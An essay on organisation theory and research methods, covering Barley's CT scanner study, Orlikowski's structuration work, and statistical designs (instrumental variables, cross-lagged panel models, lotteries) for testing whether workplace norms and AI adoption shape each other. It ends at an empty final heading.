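Leonardi and Barley argue that researchers have confused the question of whether physical things or ideas cause people's behaviour with the question of whether people could have made things turn out differently. Woodward's explanation was largely physical and left managers little choice. The Marxist writer Harry Braverman also thought the outcome was inevitable, but he thought the cause was an idea, the managerial belief that some people should plan the work and others carry it out. Ergonomists think the causes are physical but that people can still change the outcome.

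Leonardi's research on car-crash testing shows why the physical side matters. Until the early 1980s, design engineers planned the structure of a car and technicians crashed real cars to test it. In the late 1980s, carmakers began to use software that simulated crashes in detail, which required skills that neither group had. By the mid-1990s, a new occupation, performance engineering, had developed around the software. As the software's predictions became more reliable, performance engineers became central to car development, and design engineers lost status and power.

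Over the same period, carmakers adopted online communication tools and shared databases, which let them spread crash-safety work around the world but left roles and power largely unchanged. Orlikowski had compared one program across several workplaces, whereas this research compares different technologies within one kind of work, so differences between industries can't explain the result. Leonardi and Barley suggest that technologies that produce new kinds of information may change work more than those that help people do existing tasks faster. Evidence from one industry isn't enough to establish this, but if it holds for AI, a model that predicts something no employee could work out should disrupt roles more than one that drafts routine emails.

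Organisations that are free to choose could still end up alike. Before buying an expensive technology, companies often visit others that already have it. They also hire trainers and consultants, who tend to teach every client the same methods. A technology's properties can also make other choices too difficult or costly. Mutual adaptation is therefore compatible with convergence, although this makes the theory harder to test.

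### What would count against mutual adaptation

The claim that organisations and technology shape each other rules out very little. A structuration theorist can say that Beta's consultants reproduce the firm's rules when they obey the tools and change those rules when they evade the tools. Jones and Karsten report that the sociologist Ian Craib thought structuration gave researchers nothing to test, and that Margaret Archer had a similar complaint. Giddens partly agreed. He didn't intend the theory as a research programme and preferred people to use its concepts sparingly, as reminders of what to look for.

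The claim that organisations and technology change each other is hard to disprove, because anyone who watches a workplace for long enough will find some influence in each direction. Determinists create the same problem when they call every local difference temporary. The claim of mutual change therefore needs to specify what changes, and by how much. In the weak version, conditions in an organisation alter a technology's effects, while in the strong version, the organisation alters the technology itself.

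A little algebra makes the difference clearer. Let T be how heavily an organisation uses a technology, and let x be some condition that existed beforehand, such as how fiercely staff compete for promotion. The resulting change in a norm is then

ΔN = (b + d·x)·T

A hard determinist expects d to be about zero, meaning that equal use has the same effect everywhere. The weak version requires only that d differ from zero. Soft determinists can accept a small d, because they already allow for differences in pace and detail. A d large enough to reverse the direction of the change in some organisations would count against them. Orlikowski's study of Notes doesn't show such a reversal. Sharing increased at Zeta and hardly changed among Alpha's consultants, but the software didn't make people share less anywhere.

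The strong version needs a second equation for the change in the technology's features, ΔF = g·x, where g isn't zero. For a feedback loop, the features or people's later use must respond to ΔN, the part of the norm that the technology changed.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Conditions in the organisation alter the technology's effects | Organisations with very different norms use the technology equally and see the same changes |
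| Strong | The organisation also alters the technology | The technology's features stay the same, or change in the same way whatever its users' norms are |
| Closed loop | The technology changes a norm, which then alters later use or the technology | Later use and modifications follow only the norms people held before the technology arrived |

If "the technology" means a technology-in-practice, any new habit counts as a change in the technology, and the strong version is true by definition. Testing it therefore requires checking whether the artefact itself changed, including its code, settings, permissions and built-in instructions. By that standard, Beta and Zeta support the strong version, but Alpha's consultants don't.

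These tests are easiest to run where one organisation both builds and uses a tool, as Beta did. Leonardi and Barley warn that it could take many years to trace how users influence a mass-market product, because its designers are far away and its users want different things. Products that a company buys and then modifies for itself fall in between. They tend to change faster than mass-market products, and the changes are easier to trace.

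### Whether software can contain a norm

In 1992, Orlikowski wrote that designers build norms into technology, but by 1999 had come to the view that designers can build in features but not rules, because a rule exists only while people act on it. Tax software, for example, comes with a form to fill in, but a user can print the form blank and complete it by hand, or open the program just to study its design.

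Jones and Karsten agree that the earlier view is inconsistent with Giddens, who thought that social structure exists only in people's memories and actions. But they also report that some critics think Giddens overstates how free people are. A landless peasant at the start of capitalism, for example, could in theory refuse to work for wages but had no other way to survive. Other critics point out that physical things last and so limit what people can do at any given moment.

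Orlikowski's account of a water tunnel in Lancashire, England, supports these critics. The tunnel's designers in the 1970s expected demand for water to grow and assumed that the pumps would run continuously. Demand didn't grow, so the system stood idle for weeks at a time and a large void formed in the tunnel. Methane exploded there and killed several people. The designers' assumption still had an effect, although by then they had long gone and the operators knew nothing of it.

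The tunnel shows that a design can preserve the consequences of an expectation after people have forgotten it, but not that the design contains a norm, which also requires people to approve or disapprove of each other's behaviour. At Beta, the software provided the standard layout, and managers reprimanded people who didn't use it. If the reprimands had stopped, the norm might have faded, but many consultants would probably have kept the layout because it was quicker. Orlikowski's later view is therefore right about what a norm is, but the earlier one better explains why old ways of working can outlast the people who wanted them.

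The difference matters most when software moves from one organisation to another. Beta's own consultants could complain to project managers, who could get the tools changed. Beta also sold its tools to clients, whose programmers got the same built-in assumptions about how to work but didn't have colleagues who had made those assumptions and could alter them. The software and the organisation could therefore change each other at Beta, while the same software could influence clients mostly without being changed by them.

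## The CT scanner study: one technology in two hospitals

Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986) compared two hospitals in much the same position as Beta's clients. Each had a new CT scanner designed by somebody else, and the scanners were identical. If the two radiology departments still ended up working differently, the machine alone can't explain why. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* that researchers have widely cited the study as refuting both determinism and the opposite view that only people's interpretations matter.

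Barley was trying to explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. According to AcaWiki's *Technology as an occasion for structuring*, some supported influence from technology, others influence from people, and others an interaction between the two. He treated the inconsistency as the finding and looked for a process that could start from similar conditions and lead to different outcomes.

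Stephen Barley did the research for his dissertation at two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, he began observing months before the scanners arrived, so he knew how people in each department had treated each other beforehand. He shadowed doctors and technologists for nearly nine months after the scanners went into use.

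Before CT, radiologists and technologists had little need to talk. Only radiologists, the doctors who specialise in medical images, had the right to interpret them. Technologists ran the equipment and could recognise anatomy, but they had no training in interpretation (Huang, 2024, *Summary and reflection on 'Technology as an Occasion for Structuring'*). A complete X-ray of an arm consisted of four standard pictures, which a technologist could take without knowing what the doctor hoped to find. CT was new and had few standard procedures, so the person at the controls needed some idea of what disease would look like in a scan to produce a useful one. Doctors also often changed their minds about how to scan once they saw the first images.

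### Three good weeks at Suburban

Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists with CT experience, and transferred in two technologists who had none. Barley sorted the conversations he heard into recurring patterns, which he called scripts. In one, a technologist would justify a decision that nobody had questioned, and the radiologist would confirm it. In another, the radiologist would state a preference and often explain it, sometimes with a long discussion of disease that would have been unusual elsewhere in the department. As the technologists showed their competence, he left more to them. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together.

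In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the unit. The technologists now knew more about the images than most of the doctors. When a doctor asked a misguided question, the technologists supplied the right information while trying not to seem to be teaching. Sometimes a doctor had to ask a technologist whether a scan showed disease. Barley called this a role reversal, and it made both sides uncomfortable. "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job", one technologist said nervously.

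Radiologists also blamed technologists for faults in the machine. The technologists came to believe that these radiologists knew less than they should. The radiologists, worried about making a serious mistake, became hostile and began staying in their office to save face, and the technologists made the routine decisions without them.

### Orders and questions at Urban

Urban recruited one radiologist with CT experience and paired him with one of its own who had kept up with the research. Its eight technologists came from other kinds of imaging and had never used a body scanner. The radiologists gave orders, usually without explaining them, sometimes contradicted themselves, and at times took over the controls. The technologists couldn't see a method in this, so they kept asking what to do next. The radiologists concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and took even more control.

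After four weeks the radiologists at Urban tried to break this dependence by staying in their office. The technologists walked there to ask questions, and the doctors answered with sarcasm. Two weeks later the radiologists gave up and went back to the scanner. At Suburban, technologists took over when the doctors left the room.

The next change came on day 105, when Urban transferred the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent, and radiologists without CT experience began rotating through, as they had at Suburban. The new doctors openly asked the technologists for help, and soon the two groups were giving each other directions and following them. Doctors stayed in the room, and Huang adds that the technologists were still deferential.

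Barley also tracked the percentage of operating decisions that doctors made. At Suburban, doctors made most of these decisions at first, but technologists took over a large part after the new radiologists arrived. At Urban, doctors made a high percentage for 15 weeks, and technologists made an appreciable share only after the staffing change. Barley described Suburban as the more decentralised department. In his abstract, which Johnson, Langley and colleagues (2007) reprint in a collection on strategy, he calls the results "divergent forms of organization".

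This measure misleadingly makes Suburban look like the better outcome for technologists. They had more freedom there because the doctors had left. Black and colleagues replaced Barley's single scale with three patterns. Suburban went from collaboration to "occupational separation", while Urban went from "professional dominance" by the doctors to collaboration. The arrival of inexperienced radiologists therefore damaged cooperation at Suburban but helped to create it at Urban.

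### A model of who gets to learn

Barley had suggested that the distribution of expertise might explain the difference, but he did not specify which expertise mattered or how. Black and colleagues built a simulation based on his suggestion, with separate knowledge of how to operate the scanner and how to read its images.

For operating the scanner, let D be the share of procedures that doctors can perform and T the share that technologists can perform, each between 0 and 1. The parameter a is the strength of the doctors' bias towards giving new work to whoever knows more, and τ is the time it takes to learn. The model is then:

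- Relative knowledge: r = D / T
- Doctors' share of the procedures nobody knows yet: g = r^a / (1 + r^a)
- Technologists' share of all decisions: T + (1 − g)(1 − D)(1 − T)
- Doctors' share of all decisions: D(1 − T) + g(1 − D)(1 − T)
- Technologists' rate of learning: (technologists' share − T) / τ
- Doctors' rate of learning: (doctors' share − D) / τ

Technologists perform every procedure they know, even if the doctors know it too. Doctors perform the ones that only they know. The groups split the procedures that neither knows, (1 − D)(1 − T), according to their relative knowledge, r. People learn by attempting more than they can already do, and this learning changes r, which determines who attempts the next new procedure.

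The second equation in the printed article has (1 + r)^a as its denominator, which must be a misprint. With that denominator, doctors would get only a quarter of the new procedures when both groups know the same amount and a is 2. The article describes a as a preference for the more skilled group, so equally skilled groups should each get half, as they do in the form above.

Black and colleagues set the parameter *a* to 2, a mild bias towards the more skilled. They started doctors at 0.5 in both hospitals. Technologists started at 0.3 in Suburban, where half of them had experience, and at 0.1 in Urban. Everything else was the same.

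For Suburban, r is 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. Its square is 2.78, so doctors take 2.78 / 3.78 of the new procedures, about 74%. Nobody yet knows 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of all procedures. The technologists therefore make 0.3 + 0.265 × 0.35 of the decisions, which comes to about 39%. The same steps for Urban give a much lower figure:

| First step | Suburban | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Relative knowledge, r | 1.67 | 5 |
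| Doctors' share of new procedures, g | 0.735 | 0.962 |
| Procedures nobody knows | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Technologists' share of decisions | 39% | 12% |
| Doctors' share of decisions | 61% | 88% |
| Technologists' learning, in units of 1/τ | 0.093 | 0.017 |
| Doctors' learning, in units of 1/τ | 0.107 | 0.383 |

The misprinted equation would have put the technologists at 51% and 24%, and Urban's novices would have learned about eight times as fast. That wouldn't fit the simulation, in which the novices hardly learn at all.

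The last two rows explain why the gap persists. In this model, technologists learn only from their share of new procedures, not from repeating familiar ones, and at Urban that share is less than 4%. The doctors learn quickly, so r rises from 5 and they take an even larger part of the new work. At Suburban, the doctors initially learn slightly faster than the technologists in absolute terms, but the technologists start with less knowledge and gain more in proportion. So r falls, the technologists do more of the new work, and they eventually run most of the scans. A difference of 20 percentage points in one group's starting knowledge is enough to make the two departments develop in opposite directions.

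But if these equations ran for long enough without other changes, Urban's technologists would catch up and run the scanner too. The technologists' learning rate simplifies to (1 − g)(1 − D)(1 − T) / τ, which stays above zero as long as anything remains to be learned. This follows from the assumption, which Black and colleagues admit may seem generous, that doctors step aside whenever a technologist knows what to do. In this part of the model, the hospitals differ only in speed, which a soft determinist could accept.

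### When technologists know too much

Operating skill can't explain why Suburban's doctors left the room, so Black and colleagues' model also includes knowledge of how to read the scans. Doctors and technologists gain this knowledge only while doctors take part in scanning. They define the threat of role reversal as the fraction of this knowledge that technologists have and doctors lack. In the model, even a small threat makes doctors take part much less.

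This creates a second loop, in which a doctor who feels exposed stays away, doesn't learn to read the new images, and still finds the technologists' knowledge threatening when he comes back. His absence also stops the technologists from learning more about diagnosis. At Suburban, three weeks of good teaching had given the technologists just enough knowledge to embarrass the next doctors. Urban's technologists had learned so little under their first radiologists that the newcomers had nothing to fear and stayed, which partly explains the later cooperation there.

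Black and colleagues then varied how much the technologists and doctors knew at the start. After nine months, they scored each simulated department on how well its technologists could operate the scanner and its doctors could read the results. Departments where both groups began as novices reached 99% of their potential, and those where both began as experts reached 96%. Departments with expert doctors and novice technologists reached only 55%, and those with expert technologists and novice doctors reached 75%. Black and colleagues advise hospitals to consider how expertise is balanced between the two groups, as well as the total, and suggest joint training where hospitals can't hire for balance.

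Those percentages don't measure diagnostic accuracy, because Barley's article contained no data on it. The model also leaves out the possibility that experienced technologists taught inexperienced ones, which might have helped the two novices at Suburban.

The model's agreement with the two hospitals is also weak evidence that it is right. Black and colleagues built it by comparing its output with Barley's account and revising it, and they inferred the starting values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 from his description of the staff, since nobody had tested the technologists. The simulation treats the staffing changes as outside events, although Urban's doctors decided which technologists seemed least competent after months of giving them little chance to learn. It also has no separate step for the two weeks when those doctors stayed in their office, which were the closest thing in the study to an experiment.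 A proper test would be to measure both groups' knowledge at other hospitals before a new machine arrived and use the model to predict what would happen.

### Hunter's reanalysis

The claim that the hospitals diverged also has a statistical problem. In *Same technology, different outcome?*, Hunter (2010) reanalysed Barley's data on operating decisions with three changes.

Barley had used the raw proportions, but Hunter applied an arcsine transformation, a common adjustment for proportions. In its usual form it replaces a proportion p with arcsin(√p), which stretches the scale near both ends, so a fall from 90% to 80% counts for about 1.4 times as much as a fall from 50% to 40%. This could matter at Urban, where doctors' share started high.

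Hunter also replaced Barley's linear regression, which assumes a constant rate of change, with a power curve, which allows change to slow over time. Finally, Hunter used fewer dummy variables when analysing the hospitals together. These variables take the value 1 during a given phase and 0 otherwise, so that each phase can have its own level. Hunter's 2003 working paper had argued more bluntly that Barley had left out some dummy variables and misinterpreted others, leading to "erroneous conclusions".

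With these changes, the departments no longer differed in how fast they decentralised or how many phases they went through. Hunter concluded that researchers should expect organisations to differ even when they look alike, consider both the technology's properties and its setting, and decide in advance what will count as a different outcome.

The last recommendation is the most damaging to the study's reputation. The hospitals may have changed at the same rate, but they plainly differed in whether doctors were in the room. Summaries of the study also disagree. AcaWiki contrasts doctors and technologists working side by side with the two groups working apart, while Talking About Organizations describes the results as similar and only the paths as different.

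The departments may still have differed in ways that Hunter's result doesn't rule out. Doctors in one could have kept a larger share of decisions throughout, even if both departments handed them over at the same pace. With only two hospitals, failing to find a difference in rates is also weak evidence that none existed. The reanalysis covers the counts of decisions, so it doesn't challenge the conversations Barley recorded. Technologists did teach doctors in secret at Suburban, and doctors did seize the controls at Urban.

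### What the scanners can settle

The two hospitals had the same technology and different outcomes, but their staff also differed in experience. Half of Suburban's technologists had used CT before, and none of Urban's had. The different outcomes still count against hard determinism, under which a machine has the same effect whoever runs it. But given the gap in experience, the study is evidence that expertise alters a technology's effects, which is the weak version of mutual adaptation. Neither hospital is known to have changed the scanner itself.

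Norms played a part that the counts of decisions don't capture. Both departments initially expected doctors to interpret images and technologists not to correct them. At Suburban, this expectation made role reversals so embarrassing that doctors avoided the machine. This supports claim A, that existing norms affect how an organisation uses a technology. The norm caused trouble only where technologists knew enough to break it, which shows why one norm can have different effects in two places.

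The evidence that the scanner changed a norm is weaker. Barley measured who made decisions, and people can make decisions that nobody thinks they should be making. The best sign of a change is that Suburban's technologists disapproved of doctors who didn't understand the scans. But the doctors' withdrawal protected the old expectation by removing the occasions on which anyone might break it. The loop in the model runs through knowledge, because using the scanner changes who knows what, and that changes who uses it next. A loop that ran through norms would require people to change their view of who ought to decide.

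Nine months may have been too short for doctors' authority to change. Black and colleagues argue that this authority comes from years of training and credentials, and looks fixed only because it changes more slowly than skill with a scanner. Their model depends on it, since doctors decide both who runs a scan and whether to attend. They say the model can't predict what happens where the difference in power is smaller or more than two occupations are involved, so it doesn't apply to a team of software engineers of similar rank who start using the same coding agent.

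Barley's 1990 follow-up, also based on two radiology departments, gives the machine a larger role than many people who cite him do. In it, Barley argues that a technology's material properties change the tasks and skills in people's roles, which changes how they deal with others, and this in turn changes the organisation's social networks.

A determinist can also point to the standard division of labour that Huang describes in today's CT departments, in which radiologists set the protocol for each scan and interpret the images, while technologists carry out the scan and check image quality. If that description is typical, the early differences between departments gave way to a common arrangement. The scanner's technical requirements may have caused this, but shared training can also make departments alike, and CT technologists now have certification programmes that didn't exist at the time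 of Barley's study.

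## Study designs that can tell the two directions apart

Barley spent most of a year watching a dozen technologists and the doctors they worked with. A single survey can reach thousands of workers in a week, but it can't show whether a norm led people to use AI or AI use changed the norm.

Suppose researchers ask people at many firms how strongly colleagues expect each other to share what they know, and how much they use AI. The answers correlate at 0.5. Let N be the strength of the norm and U the amount of AI use, both scaled to have a variance of 1. Each may depend on the other:

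- N = β·U + e
- U = α·N + f

β is the effect of AI use on the norm (claim B), α is the effect of the norm on AI use (claim A), and e and f stand for everything else that affects them. The correlation would be 0.5 if β were 0.5 and α were zero, or the other way round. It would also be 0.5 if both effects were about 0.27, or if both were zero and good management raised e and f together. The survey gives researchers three numbers (the two variances and the covariance), but the equations have five unknowns: α, β, the variances of e and f, and the covariance between them. Surveying more people would make the three numbers more precise, but there would still be too few to solve for all five unknowns.

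A correlation may also mislead if the same person answers both questions, because someone in a good mood may rate both colleagues and software more generously. Antonakis, Bendahan and colleagues (2010) include this "common-methods bias" in their list of such problems in *On Making Causal Claims*. They argue that when an unmeasured cause is involved, the estimated effect "simply has no meaning". That goes a little too far, because the correlation could still help a software company guess which firms will buy AI, although a manager couldn't use it to predict what would happen if the norm changed.

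### One outside push for each direction

Economists faced the same problem with prices, which depend on how much people buy and also affect it. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) describes how the economist P.G. Wright solved it for flaxseed in 1928. Weather changed the harvest but not how much flaxseed buyers wanted at a given price, so Wright used it to estimate how buyers respond to price. The price of substitutes such as cottonseed changed how much flaxseed buyers wanted but not the cost of growing flax, so he used it to estimate how growers respond. He estimated that a 1% rise in price cut the amount buyers wanted by 0.8% and raised the amount growers supplied by 2.4%.

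For norms and AI, this means adding an outside push to each equation:

- N = β·U + p·W + e
- U = α·N + q·Z + f

Z changes AI use and affects the norm only through that use. W changes the norm and affects AI use only through the norm. If neither push is related to the other or to e and f, then:

- β = covariance of N and Z ÷ covariance of U and Z
- α = covariance of U and W ÷ covariance of N and W

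Z could be a lottery for AI licences, and W could be a lottery that decides which managers start asking for help in front of their staff. Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) give the same rule in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*: when two variables affect each other at the same time, each outcome needs its own predictor.

Even a perfect experiment that randomised licences would therefore estimate only β, the effect of AI use on norms, and leave α, the effect of norms on AI use, unknown. That would do little to settle the dispute over determinism, because every view already accepts that AI use can change norms. An experiment that randomised norms could estimate α, but norms are much harder to assign at random than licences.

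With both numbers, researchers could also calculate how strong the loop is. If an outside cause raises AI use by one unit, the norm changes by β, which changes AI use by a further αβ, and so on, until the total rise is 1 / (1 − αβ). If β is 0.3 and α is 0.2, the loop adds only about 6% to the original rise, which a soft determinist could accept. If both are 0.8, the total is nearly three times the original rise. N must be the same norm in both equations, because effects that run through two different norms don't form a loop.

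### Surveying the same firms again

Psychologists usually approach the problem without outside pushes, by surveying the same people or groups at least twice and using the order of events. They call each round of the survey a wave. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles on mutual influence, more than 90% of which used a method called the cross-lagged panel model. With two waves, its equations are:

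- N₂ = s·N₁ + β·U₁ + e₂
- U₂ = r·U₁ + α·N₁ + f₂

The numbers s and r measure how much of each variable carries over from one wave to the next. A positive β means that, among firms that started with the same norm, the heavier users of AI had a stronger norm later. The later norm can't have caused the earlier AI use, but something else may have caused both.

To see how badly this can go wrong, suppose that the quality of management never changes and supplies half the variance of both measures. The other half is luck, which is different each time. The norm and AI use have no effect on each other. Any two of the four measurements then correlate at 0.5, whether they measure the same thing or not. The standard formula for the cross-lagged effect takes the correlation between U₁ and N₂, subtracts the part that runs through N₁, and rescales the result:

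β = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33

The calculation for α is identical, so researchers would conclude that norms and AI use reinforce each other. In a commentary on *The longitudinal impact of emotional intelligence and psychological empowerment*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) give the same figure for a false effect produced by a common cause.

The false effect appears because one norm score is an imperfect guide to how well a firm is managed. If two firms have the same score, the one that uses more AI is probably better managed, and its norm score will probably be higher next time. A bigger sample doesn't remove this effect. With 400 firms, the standard error would be about 0.05, so a false effect of 0.33 would look almost certain to be real.

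Sorjonen and colleagues suggest a check in which researchers estimate the effect of AI use on the change in the norm three times, holding fixed the earlier norm, then the later norm, then neither. In the example above, the three estimates are 0.33, −0.33 and 0, and this disagreement is a reason to doubt the effect. Sorjonen and colleagues applied the check to a study of 416 university administrators in China, which had concluded that emotional intelligence increases engagement at work. The effect was positive when they held earlier engagement fixed and negative in the other two versions.

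A real effect can also fail this check. Suppose the norm and AI use start with a correlation of 0.5, half of the norm carries over, and AI use has a true effect of 0.1. The correlation between early AI use and the later norm is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.35, and the version that holds neither fixed gives 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15. Failing the check therefore means only that the data don't establish an effect, which is all that Sorjonen and colleagues claim.

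### Separating a firm's character from its changes

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable differences can mislead researchers about whether an effect exists, which direction is stronger and even whether the effect is positive. Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, gives every firm its own long-run level. For one firm in wave t:

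- Nₜ = μₜ + I + nₜ
- Uₜ = νₜ + J + uₜ
- nₜ = s·nₜ₋₁ + β·uₜ₋₁ + eₜ
- uₜ = r·uₜ₋₁ + α·nₜ₋₁ + fₜ

μₜ and νₜ are the averages for all firms in that wave. I and J are the firm's lasting differences from those averages, and nₜ and uₜ are its temporary departures from its own usual level. β now shows whether a firm that uses more AI than usual has a stronger norm than usual at the next wave. This can differ from the result of comparing firms with each other. In Usami's example, hard exercise triggers heart attacks in some people, although people who exercise regularly have a lower risk. In the management example, I and J would absorb the quality of management, and both cross-lagged effects would fall to zero.

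This model needs at least three waves. Two waves of two measures produce 10 variances and covariances, and the ordinary model already uses all 10. The random intercepts add three unknowns, which are the variances of I and J and their covariance. Three waves produce 21 variances and covariances, just enough to estimate the model's 20 unknowns. In the review that Usami cites, 39% of the studies had only two waves and couldn't have used this model.

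The random intercepts remove only causes that stay constant. If a good manager arrives halfway through the study, encourages people to help each other and buys AI, the estimates will wrongly show influence between helping and AI adoption. *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* describes the same problem for any shared cause that changes but persists from one wave to the next. Measurement error also biases the estimates. According to Usami, a related model that allows for this error needs at least four waves, and perhaps ten to give stable estimates.

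Muthén and Asparouhov raise a more basic difficulty. They present six models that fit three waves of data equally well, so researchers can't choose between them on statistical grounds. In one model, each variable affects the other only at the next wave. In another, the variables affect each other only within the same wave. Two more include a same-wave effect, but in opposite directions. Muthén and Asparouhov think that researchers can often find some support for a direction of influence, but that its timing is much harder to establish.

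The size of the estimate depends on the gap between waves too. Suppose AI use changes a norm by 0.10 a month, while the norm keeps 90% of any departure from month to month and AI use keeps 60%. If nothing runs the other way, researchers would find these effects:

| Gap between waves | Estimated effect of AI use on the norm |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.10 |
| 4 months | 0.18 |
| 12 months | 0.09 |
| 24 months | 0.03 |

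All four figures describe the same process. Two teams could measure identical firms, one team every four months and the other every two years, and reach opposite conclusions about whether AI matters.

### Lotteries, rollouts and instruments

A company with fewer AI licences than requests can choose at random which teams get them first. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average in management, skill and everything else, measured or not. Antonakis and colleagues therefore treat the randomised field experiment as the gold standard. Researchers have already run one on access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

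To measure effects on norms, researchers should use the lottery to assign licences to whole teams. If they assign licences to individuals, those without one still see colleagues using AI and form opinions about it. The norm may then change for everyone on the team, and comparing members with and without licences will show no effect.

More often, a company introduces AI to a few departments at a time for its own reasons. Researchers can compare how norms change in the early departments and in those still waiting over the same months. If the norm score rises from 50 to 58 in the first group and from 50 to 53 in the second, the estimated effect is 5 points. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Managers may start with their keenest departments, where norms were perhaps changing already, so researchers need several measurements before the rollout. The comparison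 also ends when the last department gets access, possibly before any norm has had time to change.

Some people with access to AI ignore their licence, and some without one use a private account. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) relates Wright's kind of problem to randomised experiments in which people don't do what the lottery assigned them to do. Suppose access raises the share of people who use AI from 30% to 70% and raises the average norm score by 2 points. Dividing 2 by 0.4 gives an estimate that using AI raises the norm score by 5 points among people whose behaviour the lottery changed. This estimate doesn't reflect the effect on people who would have used AI anyway or people who refuse to use it.

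This calculation uses the lottery as an instrumental variable, which assumes that the lottery affects the norm only through AI use. That assumption is less plausible for norms than for most outcomes. When an employer buys AI for a team, its members may take the purchase as a sign that managers approve, and begin to treat each other differently before anyone has used it. If this accounts for 1 of the 2 points, the true effect of use is 2.5 points.

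Researchers who can't run a lottery have to find a natural event that approximates random assignment. A firm's norms in 2019 are probably a poor instrument for its norms today, even though ChatGPT can't have influenced them. Angrist and Krueger warn against using past values this way when unmeasured causes persist, and a firm that had good managers in 2019 probably still does.

Changing a norm is harder than handing out software. Researchers could truthfully tell randomly chosen teams how many of their colleagues approve of asking each other for help. If those teams began to expect more help from each other and then used AI differently, the result would give an estimate of α. A stronger intervention would change what a firm pays people for, such as the billing targets at Alpha, the consultancy where most consultants barely used Lotus Notes. But billing targets also affect how much time people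 have to learn new software, so researchers couldn't attribute the whole change in AI use to the norm.

### People who move and researchers who stay

When someone changes employer, their education and personality stay much the same while the norms around them change. If people who move to firms that welcome AI start using it more, and those who move in the other direction use it less, this supports claim A. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, follows American job changers, but to find out whether the link between AI use and outcomes such as burnout depends on workers thinking that their employer has a clear AI strategy.

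Studies of job changers can confuse the effect of a new firm's norms with that of a new manager, new tasks or different software. Someone who wants to use AI may also choose an employer for that reason. Researchers can partly check for this by looking at AI use in the months before the move. If it was already rising at the old firm, the new firm's norms can't fully explain the change. Even without these problems, such studies would show mainly how an organisation affects a newcomer, because one newcomer can rarely change an organisation enough to test claim B.

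Researchers can also follow a single workplace closely, divide its history into periods, as Barley did, and ask whether what people did in one period changed the conditions they faced in the next. For *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 members of a software organisation in 2023 and 10 of them again in 2025. Two years is long enough for expectations to change, but with only two rounds of interviews, researchers must rely on people's memories for the order of events in between.

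Fieldwork is the best way to discover how a loop might work, although measuring its size is best done with an experiment. Antonakis and colleagues doubt that case studies can establish causes, because the researcher can't control the other factors involved. Barley indeed couldn't show what would have happened at Suburban without a scanner. But statistics can only test explanations that somebody thought to measure, and a questionnaire written before the scanners arrived is unlikely to have asked whether doctors stayed in their office to avoid being embarrassed by technologists.

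The results also depend on where the researcher divides the periods. If the researcher ends a period whenever the norm seems to change, every period will appear to have produced a change. The date of an outside event, such as a vendor replacing its model, makes a better boundary.

### What the answers mean

None of these designs can make up for a poor measure of the norm. A question such as "Do you share what you know with colleagues?" measures a practice rather than a norm. To measure the norm, researchers should ask people what they believe their colleagues usually do, what their colleagues approve of, and what would happen to someone who did otherwise. They should then check that members of a team give similar answers, because if they don't, there may be no shared expectation to measure. They should also test the scale against behaviour, for example by seeing whether high-scoring teams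 reprimand people who hoard information.

A survey question can change meaning between waves even if its wording stays the same. In 2022, "I can easily get help when I'm stuck" was mostly about colleagues. In 2026, someone may agree because of Claude, so the score can rise while people help each other less. Asking about a particular situation, such as whom a new employee should go to first with a question, makes such a change in meaning less likely.

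Hidden AI use can make norms appear to affect adoption even when they don't. Suppose 60% of staff use AI at each of two firms. At the firm that tolerates it, 55% of staff admit to using AI, compared with 30% at the firm that disapproves. A survey would make disapproval appear to reduce AI use by 25 percentage points, when it only reduces how many staff admit to it. Company records don't fully solve this problem because they miss AI use through private accounts.

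Researchers can estimate how many people hide their AI use at work without asking anyone to admit it. They give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus "I have used AI at work without telling my manager". Respondents report only how many of the statements are true. If the average counts are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% have hidden their use.

Large samples can also provide less information than their size suggests. Norms belong to groups, so 500 people at one firm provide much less information about norms than 500 people at 500 firms. A standard formula gives the effective sample size as n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ), where n is the number of people, m is the number from each firm and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between firms. With 2,000 people and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 39 if they come from four firms and about 1,050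 if they come from 200.

### AI that changes during the study

Barley's scanners changed little during his fieldwork, but AI is changing quickly. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure comes from an assessment of the abilities that matter for AI research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure of task length, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

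At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(5/3.6), or about 2.6, during a five-month study, and tenfold in a year. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so an assistant that summarises meetings may have changed much less. But someone who reports using AI "daily" in both the first and last waves may have moved from asking it questions to giving it whole projects, and a model with one fixed β would treat the two as the same.

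Firms that are keen on AI upgrade to better models sooner and give AI more permissions, so researchers can't simply compare firms within each wave, as they could if every firm upgraded on the same day. Random intercepts don't remove the effect of AI quality, because it changes over time. AI quality is also partly a result of the norms under study.

A study needs to last long enough for norms to change, which may take years, but by then the AI that started the change will be obsolete. Researchers can record which model each team used, when it changed and what the team allowed it to do. They can also use the timing of upgrades. If firms signed contracts with different vendors long before anyone knew the release dates, differences in when those firms get better models are close to an external influence on AI use.

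### A plan to study both directions

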